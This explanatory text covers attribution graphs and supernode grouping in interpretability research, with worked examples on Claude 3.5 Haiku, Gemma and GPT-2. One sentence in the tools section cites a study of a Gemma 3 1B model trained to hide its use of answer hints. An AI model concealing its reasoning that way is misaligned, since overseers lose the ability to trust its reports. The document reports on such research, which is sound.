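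The graph has four kinds of node. Token nodes represent the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, feature nodes the active features at each position, output nodes the most likely next tokens, and error nodes the vectors that the researchers added back.

An edge from a feature s to a later node t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s. The virtual weight w(s→t) measures how much the input to t rises when the activation of s rises by 1, with everything frozen as described above. To find it, one takes each direction that s writes before the layer of t, follows it along every path through attention heads and the residual stream, and takes the dot product with the encoder weights of t. A technical account would call the map along these paths a Jacobian. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, note that one backward pass through the model gives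 all the edges into a node exactly. Measuring the effect of each feature by setting it to zero would need a separate run of the model for every feature.

Here is an example with invented numbers and a residual stream of only two dimensions. A "Texas" feature at layer 5 has an activation of 4. It writes (0.5, 0) to the MLP output at layer 5 and (0.3, 0.2) at layer 6. A "say Austin" feature at layer 7 has encoder weights (1, 2). If both features are at the same token position and we ignore attention and normalisation, the virtual weight is

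(0.5 × 1 + 0 × 2) + (0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2

and the edge is 4 × 1.2 = 4.8. If the "Texas" feature were at an earlier token instead, its contribution would have to travel through attention. Suppose a single head in layer 7 puts half its attention on that token and copies the vector there unchanged. The virtual weight would be 0.6 and the edge 2.4.

The "say Austin" feature has other inputs too:

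| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "City names" feature | 2 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| "Dallas" token | – | – | 0.4 |
| Error nodes | – | – | 0.9 |
| Sum | | | 6.4 |

The sum of the edges is the value that enters the feature's JumpReLU, apart from any fixed bias. If the threshold is 2, the feature is active at 6.4. Without the "Texas" edge, the sum would be 1.6 and the feature would be inactive. This holds in the local replacement model if nothing else changes, but it is a prediction about the original model.

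Because edges can be negative, one source can contribute more than 100% of a feature's activation. Ge and colleagues found this in GPT-2 with a feature that is active inside square brackets. On the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", the main positive source contributed about 103% of the feature's activation at "2" but 314% at "3", just after a bracket had closed. A closing-bracket feature with a negative contribution offset most of the excess. A list of only the largest positive contributions would omit that feature.

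Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. In the example, they supply 0.9 of the input to "say Austin", and nobody knows what that part represents or where it came from. Ge and colleagues couldn't interpret the errors, so they removed them before looking for a circuit. Keeping them in the graph is more informative because it shows how much of the explanation is missing.

Ameisen and colleagues drew a graph for a prompt that asked Haiku to write malware and disguised the words with strange spelling and capital letters. Haiku refused, and features related to refusal were active just before its answer. But almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

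### Pruning by influence on the output

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues estimate each node's influence on the output through all paths. They divide the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges entering the same node, so each node's inputs add up to 1. In the table above, the absolute values add up to 8.8, so the "Texas" feature supplies 4.8 / 8.8, or about 55%, of the input to "say Austin".

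The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Suppose "say Austin" supplies 60% of the input to the output node for "Austin", and the "Texas" feature also has a direct edge that supplies 5%. The influence of the "Texas" feature is then 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.38. For a whole graph, if A is the matrix of these shares, the influences through paths of every length are

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

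where I is the identity matrix. The algorithm ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest until they account for about 80% of the total. It then prunes the edges in a similar way but keeps about 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph accounts for. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. The stricter replacement score is the probability that a random path traced back from the output ends at a token instead of an error node. Each step is chosen in proportion to how much each node contributes to the current node's input. Pruned nodes count as errors in both scores.

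For a graph of the model completing the acronym of an "International Advanced Security Group", different pruning thresholds gave these results:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A person can plausibly read a graph of 55 nodes in one sitting, but at that size 30% of the weighted input comes from errors or pruned nodes. The pruning threshold is a choice about readability, and Ameisen and colleagues describe their default as arbitrary. A feature's absence from a pruned graph is therefore weak evidence that it played no part.

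Because the influence calculation takes absolute values, a feature that pushes against the answer counts as influential, just like one that supports it. This helps keep inhibitory features in the graph, but it means that a feature with a high influence score may either support or oppose the output.

### The Dallas graph

The best-known example comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The prompt doesn't mention Texas. The model might have worked out that the state was Texas and then found its capital, or it might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences.

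Lindsey and colleagues used the CLT with 30 million features, labelled the features in the pruned graph and grouped related ones by hand. In the resulting graph, features for "Dallas" contribute to features for "Texas", and features for the word "capital" contribute to features that promote the names of capitals in general. Both routes lead to "say Austin" features, which raise the logit for "Austin". The graph also has a more direct route from "Dallas" to "say Austin" that doesn't pass through Texas, so the two-step and shortcut explanations are compatible.

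An SAE could have revealed an active "Texas" feature on this prompt, but that would be weak evidence of two-step reasoning, because a model might well represent Texas whenever it reads about Dallas, whether or not it uses the information. The graph shows how much the "Texas" features contributed to the answer in the local replacement model, compared with other features. Lindsey and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis about Haiku, which they tested by changing features in the original model.

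The researchers report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. The Dallas graph therefore shows what the method can find under good conditions, and a new prompt will probably give a less tidy result.

### Cross-layer and per-layer graphs

Researchers could also have drawn these graphs with per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two on the 18-layer model, with 10 million features in each case. The path lengths in this table come from an analogy about capital cities, and the scores from the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone":

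| | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so per-layer and cross-layer transcoders leave about the same share of each node's input unexplained. The large gap in replacement scores probably comes mostly from path length. If a fifth of the input at every step came from error nodes, the chance of tracing a path back to a token would be 0.64 over two steps and 0.41 over four. These scores come from single examples, but across 260 prompts, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders also improved the scores more than any other change the researchers made. Both kinds of transcoder did better than a baseline of strongly active neurons.

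Per-layer paths are longer partly because models amplify the same information repeatedly. In many models, the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so information from early layers becomes relatively weaker unless later layers amplify it. A per-layer graph needs a new feature for each layer that does this. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one path included seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaced them with features in layer 1 that write to many later layers. This makes the graph easier to read and prevents one missing feature in the middle of a chain from cutting the path.

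A CLT has more parameters to learn per feature because each feature has, on average, about half as many decoder directions as the model has layers. Ameisen and colleagues still found that, with the same training compute, CLTs matched or outperformed per-layer transcoders, depending on the measure.

### Steps that a CLT can hide

The Copenhagen example also shows a drawback of shorter paths. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. If the original model really does this, the CLT graph reaches the right answer through a different mechanism, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT would then be mechanistically unfaithful.

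*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the problem on a tiny model whose mechanism is known because the researchers set its weights by hand. Its four inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 or −1, and it computes whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

- ReLU(a − b − 1) and ReLU(b − a − 1), one of which equals 1 if a and b differ
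- ReLU(c − d − 1) and ReLU(d − c − 1), one of which equals 1 if c and d differ

The second layer adds these four values, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. The result is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 if both pairs differ and 0 if only one does. The model therefore needs two steps, and removing the second-layer neuron prevents it from giving the answer.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever activating a feature in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer worked as a lookup table. Four of them detected the four combinations where the answer is yes and wrote directly to the outputs of both layers. A graph built from this CLT would show the inputs producing the answer with no intermediate step.

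The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to one layer. If it also writes a vector of length 1 to a second layer, the length of its joined decoder vector grows from 1 to √2, or about 1.41. Using a separate feature in the second layer would raise the total to 2. The shortcut therefore incurs a smaller penalty whenever early features can predict what a later layer will do. With the tanh penalty, the increase can be smaller still for a feature that is already strongly active.

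There are signs of the same effect in language models. When the researchers trained a CLT on GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders with matching training had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, features in the first two layers of a CLT made nearly all the contribution to the top output, whereas with per-layer transcoders the contribution was spread fairly evenly over the layers. The Gemma comparison is less well controlled because the two sets of transcoders came from different training projects. Neither result proves that the CLT is wrong, since nobody knows the true circuits in these models.

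One reader of the study objected that a different internal route matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy CLT on values other than 1 and −1. The researchers agreed that the test would be useful, but replied that two multiplication methods can give the same answer on every input and still be different. Which view is right depends on the purpose of the graph. A missing step may not matter to someone who wants to know which words in the prompt affected the answer, but it matters a great deal to someone asking whether the model reasoned through Texas or used a memorised shortcut, because this kind of error makes two-step reasoning look like a shortcut.

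Training encourages a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to skip intermediate steps rather than add them. This makes the Dallas result somewhat stronger, because Lindsey and colleagues still found an intermediate Texas step. A CLT graph with only a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" would be much weaker evidence that the model skipped the step. In that case, a second graph drawn with per-layer transcoders would be a sensible check, although per-layer transcoders can also be unfaithful.

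### Replications and open tools

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the AI company Goodfire applied the method to a task whose mechanism was already partly known. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible answer is a later year. They found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on the same model. An average of 79 features were active per token, and the CLT reached 59% token accuracy. Goodfire then drew a graph for the 1711 prompt and examined the features with the strongest effects on the ten most likely answers.

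Many of these features are clearly relevant. The strongest one for the answer "18" is active in text with several dates, just before the larger ones, and it promotes large numbers. But it promotes them almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another influential feature affects the answer only when the starting year is 11, which looks more like an entry in a lookup table than a general comparison. Others promote even numbers or multiples of 5, and one promotes small numbers, which is often the opposite of what the task requires.

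Goodfire regards this as a successful replication with some puzzling differences from the neuron circuit. The replication shows that another group can train a CLT and find relevant features without designing experiments for the task, but it is weaker evidence that the CLT recovers the mechanism already found in the neurons. The researchers selected features from a single prompt, and using many starting years might have produced a cleaner set. They also measured the effect of each feature on its own, although several narrow features may together do what one neuron does.

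Most people no longer need to write their own software to build these graphs. Hanna and colleagues' open-source circuit-tracer library computes and prunes graphs using per-layer or cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), for models with up to 14 billion parameters. A user can also enter a prompt on the Neuronpedia website and get a graph without writing code. By default, each graph covers the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller set accounts for 95% of the probability. The library doesn't train transcoders, so it works only for models that already have them. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library that both trains CLTs and draws graphs. Pretrained CLTs are available for some Gemma 3 models, and Singhal and Kumar used them in *Believe it or Not* to study a version of Gemma 3 1B that they had trained to hide its use of answer hints.

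Per-layer transcoders remain common in later work, probably because they are simpler to train. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used them to study planning in Qwen 3 models, with 163,840 features in each layer. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained them for a Gemma 3 model that accepts images as well as text. Beyond language models, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) applied CLTs to image classifiers and measured how much each earlier layer contributed to a later one, and *DifFRACT* (2026) built local replacement models for image generators such as FLUX.1. This work has made attribution graphs much easier to produce, but reading them still takes considerable time. With graphs from circuit-tracer, as with Goodfire's, users must decide for themselves which nodes belong together.

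## Grouping graph nodes into supernodes

A pruned attribution graph often contains several nodes with nearly the same role. Merging them into supernodes makes the graph small enough to explain, but the explanation then depends on which nodes the researcher merged. Researchers can merge nodes by hand, with a language model or with a clustering algorithm, and the criteria for similarity differ between these methods.

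### Why one concept takes several nodes

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Many features promote "during", but each was active on only some of the prompts, and features became more specific as the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) got larger. This resembles the feature splitting in wide SAEs. Someone who wants to know why the model wrote "during" probably doesn't care which of these features was active, so it makes sense to treat them as one unit.

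A smaller CLT would have more general features but capture less of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues therefore keep the large CLT and group its features afterwards. They call this an ad hoc workaround that is laborious and probably loses information.

### Grouping by hand

Ameisen and colleagues decide case by case which features to group into a supernode, depending on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. They may group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar output tokens, or have similar edges in the graph. They also generally want the members of a supernode to promote each other and to affect later nodes in the same direction.

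For example, in the graph for the acronym of the made-up National Digital Analytics Group, they merged the three "Digital" features because only the word's first letter mattered. In the diagram, the supernodes for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to supernodes such as "say D_" and "say _A", which promote a letter in a particular position. These then lead to "say DAG".

Each supernode appears as one box, no matter how many features it contains. "Say D_" has six features and "say _A" has only one, so the boxes don't represent equally large parts of the model.

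A second example shows how varied the features in a supernode can be. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model gives "basketball" a probability of 65%. One route in the graph runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. Another runs from a supernode for Michael Jordan and other celebrities to features about basketball. That supernode includes features for the name "Michael", a layer 1 feature for the full name, features for other celebrities, and several polysemantic features, one of which is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan".

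Including the "synergy" feature is reasonable, because the word isn't in the prompt and the feature responds to the name. But it belongs in the supernode only for this prompt. If the feature were active on a business report, that wouldn't be a reason to think the model was representing Michael Jordan.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate grouping by clustering features according to their decoder directions or their connections in the graph, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed. They call the process somewhat subjective. They did not measure how coherent their supernodes were and left readers to judge that from the published graphs.

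They also chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the final diagrams explain. The diagrams often leave out necessary but dull features, such as one that recognises a maths problem. A completeness score for a pruned graph therefore doesn't apply to the simplified diagram drawn from it.

### The edge between two supernodes

After grouping the nodes, researchers need a single number for the connection from one supernode to another. Ameisen and colleagues compute the edge from a source group S to a target group T as

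edge(S→T) = Σ e(t) × share(S→t) / Σ e(t)

where both sums run over the nodes t in T. The most natural reading uses the normalised edges from pruning, in which each node's inputs add up to 1. The term share(S→t) is then the part of t's input that comes from all the nodes in S, and e(t), the external fraction, is the part that comes from outside t's own supernode.

Suppose T is a "say Austin" supernode and S is a "Texas" supernode. One node in T has an external fraction of 0.8 and gets 0.4 of its input from S. Another has an external fraction of 0.4 and gets 0.2 from S. These two nodes alone would give

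(0.8 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.40 / 1.2 = 0.33

A plain average of the shares would be 0.30. The formula gives more weight to the first node because more of its input comes from outside the supernode. The second node gets most of its input from other members, so it provides less information about what activates the group.

In a real graph, these two nodes couldn't be the whole supernode. Edges run only from earlier layers to later ones, so the earliest member of any supernode gets all its input from outside the supernode. Suppose a third node is the earliest member, with an external fraction of 1 and half its input from "Texas". The edge from "Texas" to the supernode is then (0.5 + 0.32 + 0.08) / 2.2, or about 0.41.

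"Texas" now supplies half of the outside input to each of the three nodes, yet the edge is less than 0.5 because the shares still include the input that members receive from each other. An edge into a supernode whose members strongly activate one another will therefore look weaker than the same influence on a single node, and adding or removing a member can change the thickness of an arrow even though the model hasn't changed.

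Edges with opposite signs cause another problem. Suppose two nodes in S have edges of +3 and −3 to the same target. Adding their absolute values, as in pruning, gives a strong connection, while adding their signed values gives zero. Both sums hide the fact that one node has a positive effect on the target and the other a negative effect, so it is better to keep such nodes in separate groups.

### Grouping descriptions with a language model

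Grouping a graph by hand can take one to two hours, according to Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They tested whether a language model could do it by reading descriptions of the features. They drew graphs for Gemma 2 2B with per-layer transcoders and used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini for every step:

1. GPT-5 mini reads five pieces of text that activate a feature, along with the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses, and writes a short description.
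2. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and sorts them into named groups, leaving out any that seem irrelevant.
3. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50, usually adding them to an existing group or leaving them out.
4. It reviews the result, merging equivalent groups, moving misplaced features and dropping irrelevant groups.

The instructions tell it to separate features that represent a concept, features that promote the corresponding word, and features that suppress that word. They also tell it to leave out features for punctuation and grammar unless the prompt is about them. The whole process costs about five US cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585.

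Patel and colleagues compared these groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs from the circuit-tracer library. A language model wrote a description of each supernode. In the feature detection test, a model had to use that description to pick which one of ten feature descriptions belonged to a member of the supernode. In the text detection test, it had to pick which five of ten texts activated members of the supernode.

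| Groups | Features per group | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

Human and automatic groups scored almost the same on text detection. The automatic groups did much better on feature detection, but that test probably favours them. GPT-5 mini formed its groups by comparing feature descriptions, and the test measures how well feature descriptions match the group. A person may have grouped two features because of their edges, which the descriptions don't mention.

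The wrong options in the test also came from features left ungrouped. The human annotators grouped only about 34 features per graph, so many of the remaining features might have fitted one of their groups. When GPT-5 mini went through every feature, the ones it left out were mostly irrelevant and so easy to reject. This may be why the score rose from 81.9% when it considered the top 200 features to 93.4% when it considered them all. The results are good evidence that automatic groups are about as coherent as human ones, but weaker evidence that they're better.

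Patel and colleagues then tested the pipeline on 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. It produced a supernode for the right state or country in 97 cases. In two of the three failures, the pruned graph contained a suitable feature that GPT-5 mini had failed to group. In the third, the graph contained no suitable feature.

GPT-5 mini is given the prompt and the most likely next tokens, and it can surely connect Los Angeles with California, so it might produce a "California" group even if Gemma did not use that intermediate step. To test whether the supernodes affected Gemma's output, Patel and colleagues used constrained patching to change the activations of the features in the supernodes. Setting the activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling them raised it, whether or not Gemma had originally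 answered correctly. These results make it unlikely that the intermediate step came only from GPT-5 mini. They are weaker evidence about exactly which features belong in each group, since changing only half of the "California" features would probably have had a smaller effect in the same direction.

The pipeline also works on neurons, because it needs only a description of each unit. But it ignores a unit's layer, token position and edges. On arithmetic prompts, Patel and colleagues found that its labels were too coarse to show the known steps. Addition features can all look like number features, although some respond to the two inputs and others to their sum, and a group that contains both kinds hides the calculation.

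Annotation is cheap enough that researchers can search for interesting graphs without choosing a behaviour in advance. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 unfinished Wikipedia passages, which would cost about $50 at five cents each. They had another language model rate the graphs, then examined the 10 it rated highest themselves and considered two of them interesting.

One graph came from the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continued with "Fork". Several supernodes concerned rivers, although the text hadn't mentioned water, and a longer continuation named the Flathead River. Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead. The features may also respond to descriptions of roads that follow something, since roads often follow rivers. The graph doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it is a good reason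 to run an experiment.

### Grouping by responses to test prompts

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by how they respond to a few new prompts, called probes. For the Dallas prompt, a language model wrote five probes, including "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The researchers recorded each feature's activation on every token of every probe. They then applied fixed rules to give each feature a role and a name:

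- If a feature consistently peaks on the same content word, it is a detector for that word.
- If it peaks on function words such as "is" or "the" and is in layer 7 or later, it is a "say X" feature. X is a nearby content word, which usually comes next.
- If its activation is spread over much of the text, it represents a relationship.
- Most of the remaining features count as concepts, and each takes the name of the content word on which it is most active.

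Features with the same role and name form a supernode. With this method, anyone can trace a feature's assignment to a particular rule. However, Birardi and Paulo refined the thresholds on a few pilot graphs and did not test how much slightly different thresholds would change the groups.

The probes can correct a label that looks right on the original prompt. One feature in layer 20 was active on the final "is" of the Dallas prompt, so it looked like a feature for that word. But on a probe ending with "a state is the capital city", it was more than twice as active on "the", just before "capital", as on "is". The method therefore labeled it "say capital".

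For the Dallas graph, the rules grouped 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, including separate ones for Dallas, Texas and Austin. A human annotation of the same prompt grouped 21 features into five supernodes. The automatic version had a higher completeness score (0.83, compared with 0.70), which is unsurprising because it included more than 20 times as many features.

Birardi and Paulo tested the labels by trying to swap one of the model's answers for another. For instance, to change the answer from Indiana's capital to Minnesota's, they suppressed the supernodes for Indiana and amplified those for Minnesota. They counted a swap as successful if the first piece of the new answer appeared in the model's continuation.

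They compared this with two baselines. The first used random features from outside the relevant supernodes, with the same number in each layer. The second was influence-matched: it used the most influential nodes in the graph, added until their total influence equalled that of the labelled features. This second baseline matters because changing influential nodes might alter the answer whatever their labels are.

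| Task | Labelled supernodes | Random features | Influence-matched features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled supernodes clearly did better, but one should expect a single planned intervention to succeed less often than these rates suggest. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of supernodes and, if those failed, searched for a better strength. On the state capitals, the best fixed combination, state and capital, worked for 43.6% of pairs at the default strength. Adding the city supernodes reduced this to 31.5%. Birardi and Paulo also searched over strengths for the baselines, so the search can't explain most of the gap.

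Beating the influence-matched baseline shows that what the features represent matters. Many of the most influential nodes probably do the same thing for every state, such as promoting capitals in general, so amplifying them wouldn't favour Minnesota. The test provides much less evidence about where to draw the boundaries between supernodes. Moving a "Minnesota" feature from the state supernode to the capital supernode wouldn't change an intervention that amplified both supernodes.

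Human-made supernodes did about as well as the automatic ones on the one graph that had them. With Texas as the target, the human supernodes produced the intended swap for 38 of the other 49 states and the automatic ones for 40. The random baseline never produced it, and the influence-matched approach did so for at most 6 states. The automatic method saved labour, but its hundreds of extra features made little difference to the result.

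Some failed interventions showed that a supernode's label was misleading. The researchers tried to change the model's answer from the founder of Microsoft to the founder of Oculus, a virtual reality company, by amplifying a supernode labelled as the company. The model's most likely next word became "Rift", the name of an Oculus product. The supernode apparently represented the product more than the company, although its label came from a sensible rule.

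### Clustering by inputs and outputs

In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues instead group neurons based on which input tokens affect them and how the neurons affect the output. Two neurons can therefore be in the same group even if the text that most activates them looks different.

For each prompt, they calculate how much each token contributes to a neuron's activation, using the method they applied to locality bias. They also calculate how much the neuron contributes to the logits of the five most likely next tokens. This gives every neuron one list of numbers for its inputs and another for its outputs. They compare two neurons by taking the cosine similarity of their input lists, p, and of their output lists, q. After replacing any negative value with zero, they combine the two as

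similarity = 2pq / (p + q)

The similarity is the harmonic mean of p and q, which is high only if both are high. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. If two neurons respond to the same tokens but have opposite effects on the answer, q is negative and the similarity is zero.

Arora and colleagues average the similarity between two neurons over the prompts on which both appear in the circuit, then use spectral clustering to divide the neurons into groups. This produces one set of supernodes for a whole collection of prompts. For their state-capital prompts, they used 64 groups.

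They judged the groups by three standards. Members should be more similar to each other than to neurons in other groups, which they measured with a silhouette score from −1 to 1. The groups should not be too unequal in size. And pairs of neurons in the same group should not have opposite effects on every output. These were the results with 64 groups:

| Clustering method | Silhouette (higher is better) | Size inequality (lower is better) | Opposing pairs |
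|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, as used in ADAG | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary average, unnormalised version | 0.27 | 2.04 | 5.2% |
| K-means, a standard method | 0.02 | 4.16 | 10.3% |
| Standard spectral clustering | −0.18 | 7.12 | 22.5% |

The second method has the best silhouette score, so it would be the choice based on similarity within groups alone, but its groups are much more unequal. Even ADAG's score of 0.19 is fairly low, which suggests that many neurons could easily belong to a different group.

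ADAG gives each supernode two descriptions, one of the tokens that activate it and one of the outputs it promotes or suppresses. A simulator scores these descriptions, as with neuron labels. Arora and colleagues made supernodes by hand for the Dallas prompt, then compared a language model's descriptions of them with an expert's. The average scores for input descriptions were almost equal, at 0.78 for the expert and 0.77 for the language model. For output descriptions, the expert averaged 0.65 and the language model 0.81. The language model's figures come from the best of 20 attempts, so the gap in output scores probably overstates its advantage.

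On the full set of prompts, the method produced groups whose effects often matched their labels. Setting a group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and made "Oklahoma" the next most likely answer. Setting another group, labelled as opposing southern capitals, to zero raised the probability of "Austin" to 98.4%.

### Would the methods find the same groups?

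The methods can disagree even when none of them makes a mistake. Suppose three features are active on the Dallas prompt, and all of them get their input from the token "Dallas":

| Feature | Text that activates it | Effect on "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| P | Mentions of Texas | Raises it |
| Q | Mentions of Texas | Lowers it |
| R | Mentions of Dallas | Raises it |

A language model that reads descriptions would probably group P and Q under the label "Texas", unless the descriptions mentioned their opposite effects. Probe prompting would also group them if both features peaked on the word "Texas" in the probes. ADAG would separate P from Q because they have opposite effects on the answer, but it might well group P with R, which has the same input and a similar output.

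Someone grouping nodes by hand could justify merging P and R if they claim only that "Dallas" in the prompt leads to "Austin", but they must keep the two separate to claim that the model first identifies the state.

Published results show the same difference. Birardi and Paulo's method produced separate Dallas and Texas supernodes, and so did Arora and colleagues when they grouped neurons by hand. ADAG instead put the city and the state into one group, and did the same for other states, with labels such as "Los Angeles California" and "Oklahoma Tulsa".

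The prompts probably encouraged this. In each of them, the city's name is the only clue to the state, so city neurons and state neurons depend on the same token. These results involve different models and units, so they don't show that one clustering method is better. But a reader couldn't tell from ADAG's diagram alone whether the model works out the state before the capital, because both steps are in the same box.

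Agreement between methods does not prove that a supernode is a natural unit, because two methods that both rely on activating text could make the same mistake. Agreement is more convincing when the methods use different information, such as descriptions and output effects.

### What a good label score establishes

A high feature detection score shows that a group's label fits its members better than it fits other features. This is useful because a vague or mixed group would be hard to understand. But the test uses only text about the features and doesn't change anything inside the model, so a researcher could group every feature about rivers, label the group "rivers" and get an excellent score even if only one of those features affected the model's answer.

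A reasonable group can also score poorly. The "synergy" feature in the Michael Jordan supernode would probably lower the supernode's feature detection score, because the feature's description has little to do with Michael Jordan. Yet the researchers had a good reason to include it for that prompt. Some of the human groups that Patel and colleagues tested may have scored poorly for this reason, not because the annotators were careless.

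ADAG's scores concern inputs and outputs on the prompts under study, so they are more relevant to what a group does. But they still measure how well a sentence predicts numbers averaged over whichever neurons the algorithm grouped, so they can't show that the members work as a unit in the model.

One of ADAG's own examples shows the difference. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that sometimes makes Llama 3.1 8B Instruct recommend taking several leftover pills at once. Setting one of the 20 groups, labelled "urgent medication reminders", to zero reduced the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 0%. The researchers concluded that this group seemed to be responsible for following instructions in general, although the result made it look like a group for risky medical advice. The label fitted these prompts because they were all about medication.

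Showing that a supernode is a unit the model uses requires evidence that its members work together and that similar features outside it do not belong. Intervening on the whole group can show that the group matters. Comparing the result with an intervention on related features that the method left out would better test the group's boundary.

### How a bad group shows itself

The easiest problem to find is a group whose members have opposite effects. Suppose three features in a "Texas" supernode contribute +3, +2 and −4 to the logit for "Austin". Setting the whole group to zero would lower the logit by only 1, so Texas would appear to matter little. Setting just the first two to zero would lower it by 5. Arora and colleagues often found neurons with similar inputs and opposite effects. A reader can find such groups by checking the sign of each member's edges to the main later nodes, and should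 split a group if the signs differ.

One very large group is another warning sign. The worst method in ADAG's comparison had a size inequality (the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean) of 7.12 with 64 groups, which is about what one would get if a single group contained 90% of the neurons and the others shared the rest equally. A label for such a group has to be vague, and steering it changes almost everything at once. A large group is less worrying if its members have the same role, so it's worth reading a random sample of them before splitting it.

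The hardest problem to notice is a label that comes from the prompt instead of the features. Patel and colleagues found that one feature active on the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" responds to "capital" in text about loans and financial markets. Anyone who saw it active on this prompt could easily label it "capital city". The graph would then look sensible, but the label would attribute geographical knowledge to the model that this feature doesn't represent.

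Patel and colleagues try to prevent this by instructing GPT-5 mini to name groups from their members' descriptions and to put different senses of a word in separate groups. But GPT-5 mini has the prompt in its input when it writes those descriptions, so the prompt can still influence the label. One can check for this by having someone describe the same features without seeing the prompt. If they describe features labelled "capital city" as "money and investment", the original label came from the prompt.

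## Comparing neurons and learned features on the same behaviour

Researchers have traced the Dallas question with both CLT features and neurons, and found similar groups of units. Other comparisons are harder to reconcile. Learned features do better in studies of how easy the units are to interpret, sometimes by a wide margin, but a study of how many units it takes to control a behaviour found that neurons do about as well as SAE features. The studies use different models and tasks and measure different things, so the better choice of unit depends on what someone wants to find out.

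### Comparisons that favour learned features

Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoders with thresholded neurons. For this baseline, they set neuron activations below a threshold to zero and left the rest unchanged. They tried a range of thresholds, because a higher threshold leaves only stronger activations, which are easier to interpret, but discards more of the MLP's output. Both cross-layer and per-layer transcoders beat this baseline on interpretability and reconstruction.

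That is good evidence against using only strongly active neurons, but weaker evidence against neurons in general. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 3 and adds 0.1 to the answer's logit per unit of activation, while another has an activation of 0.5 and adds 4 per unit. The first contributes 0.3 and the second contributes 2, but an activation threshold of 1 keeps the first and discards the second. Arora and colleagues point out that the more direct comparison would use the same gradient-based tracing method and replace the CLT features with neurons. Ameisen and colleagues don't report that comparison, though they say that graphs built from neurons can produce useful insights.

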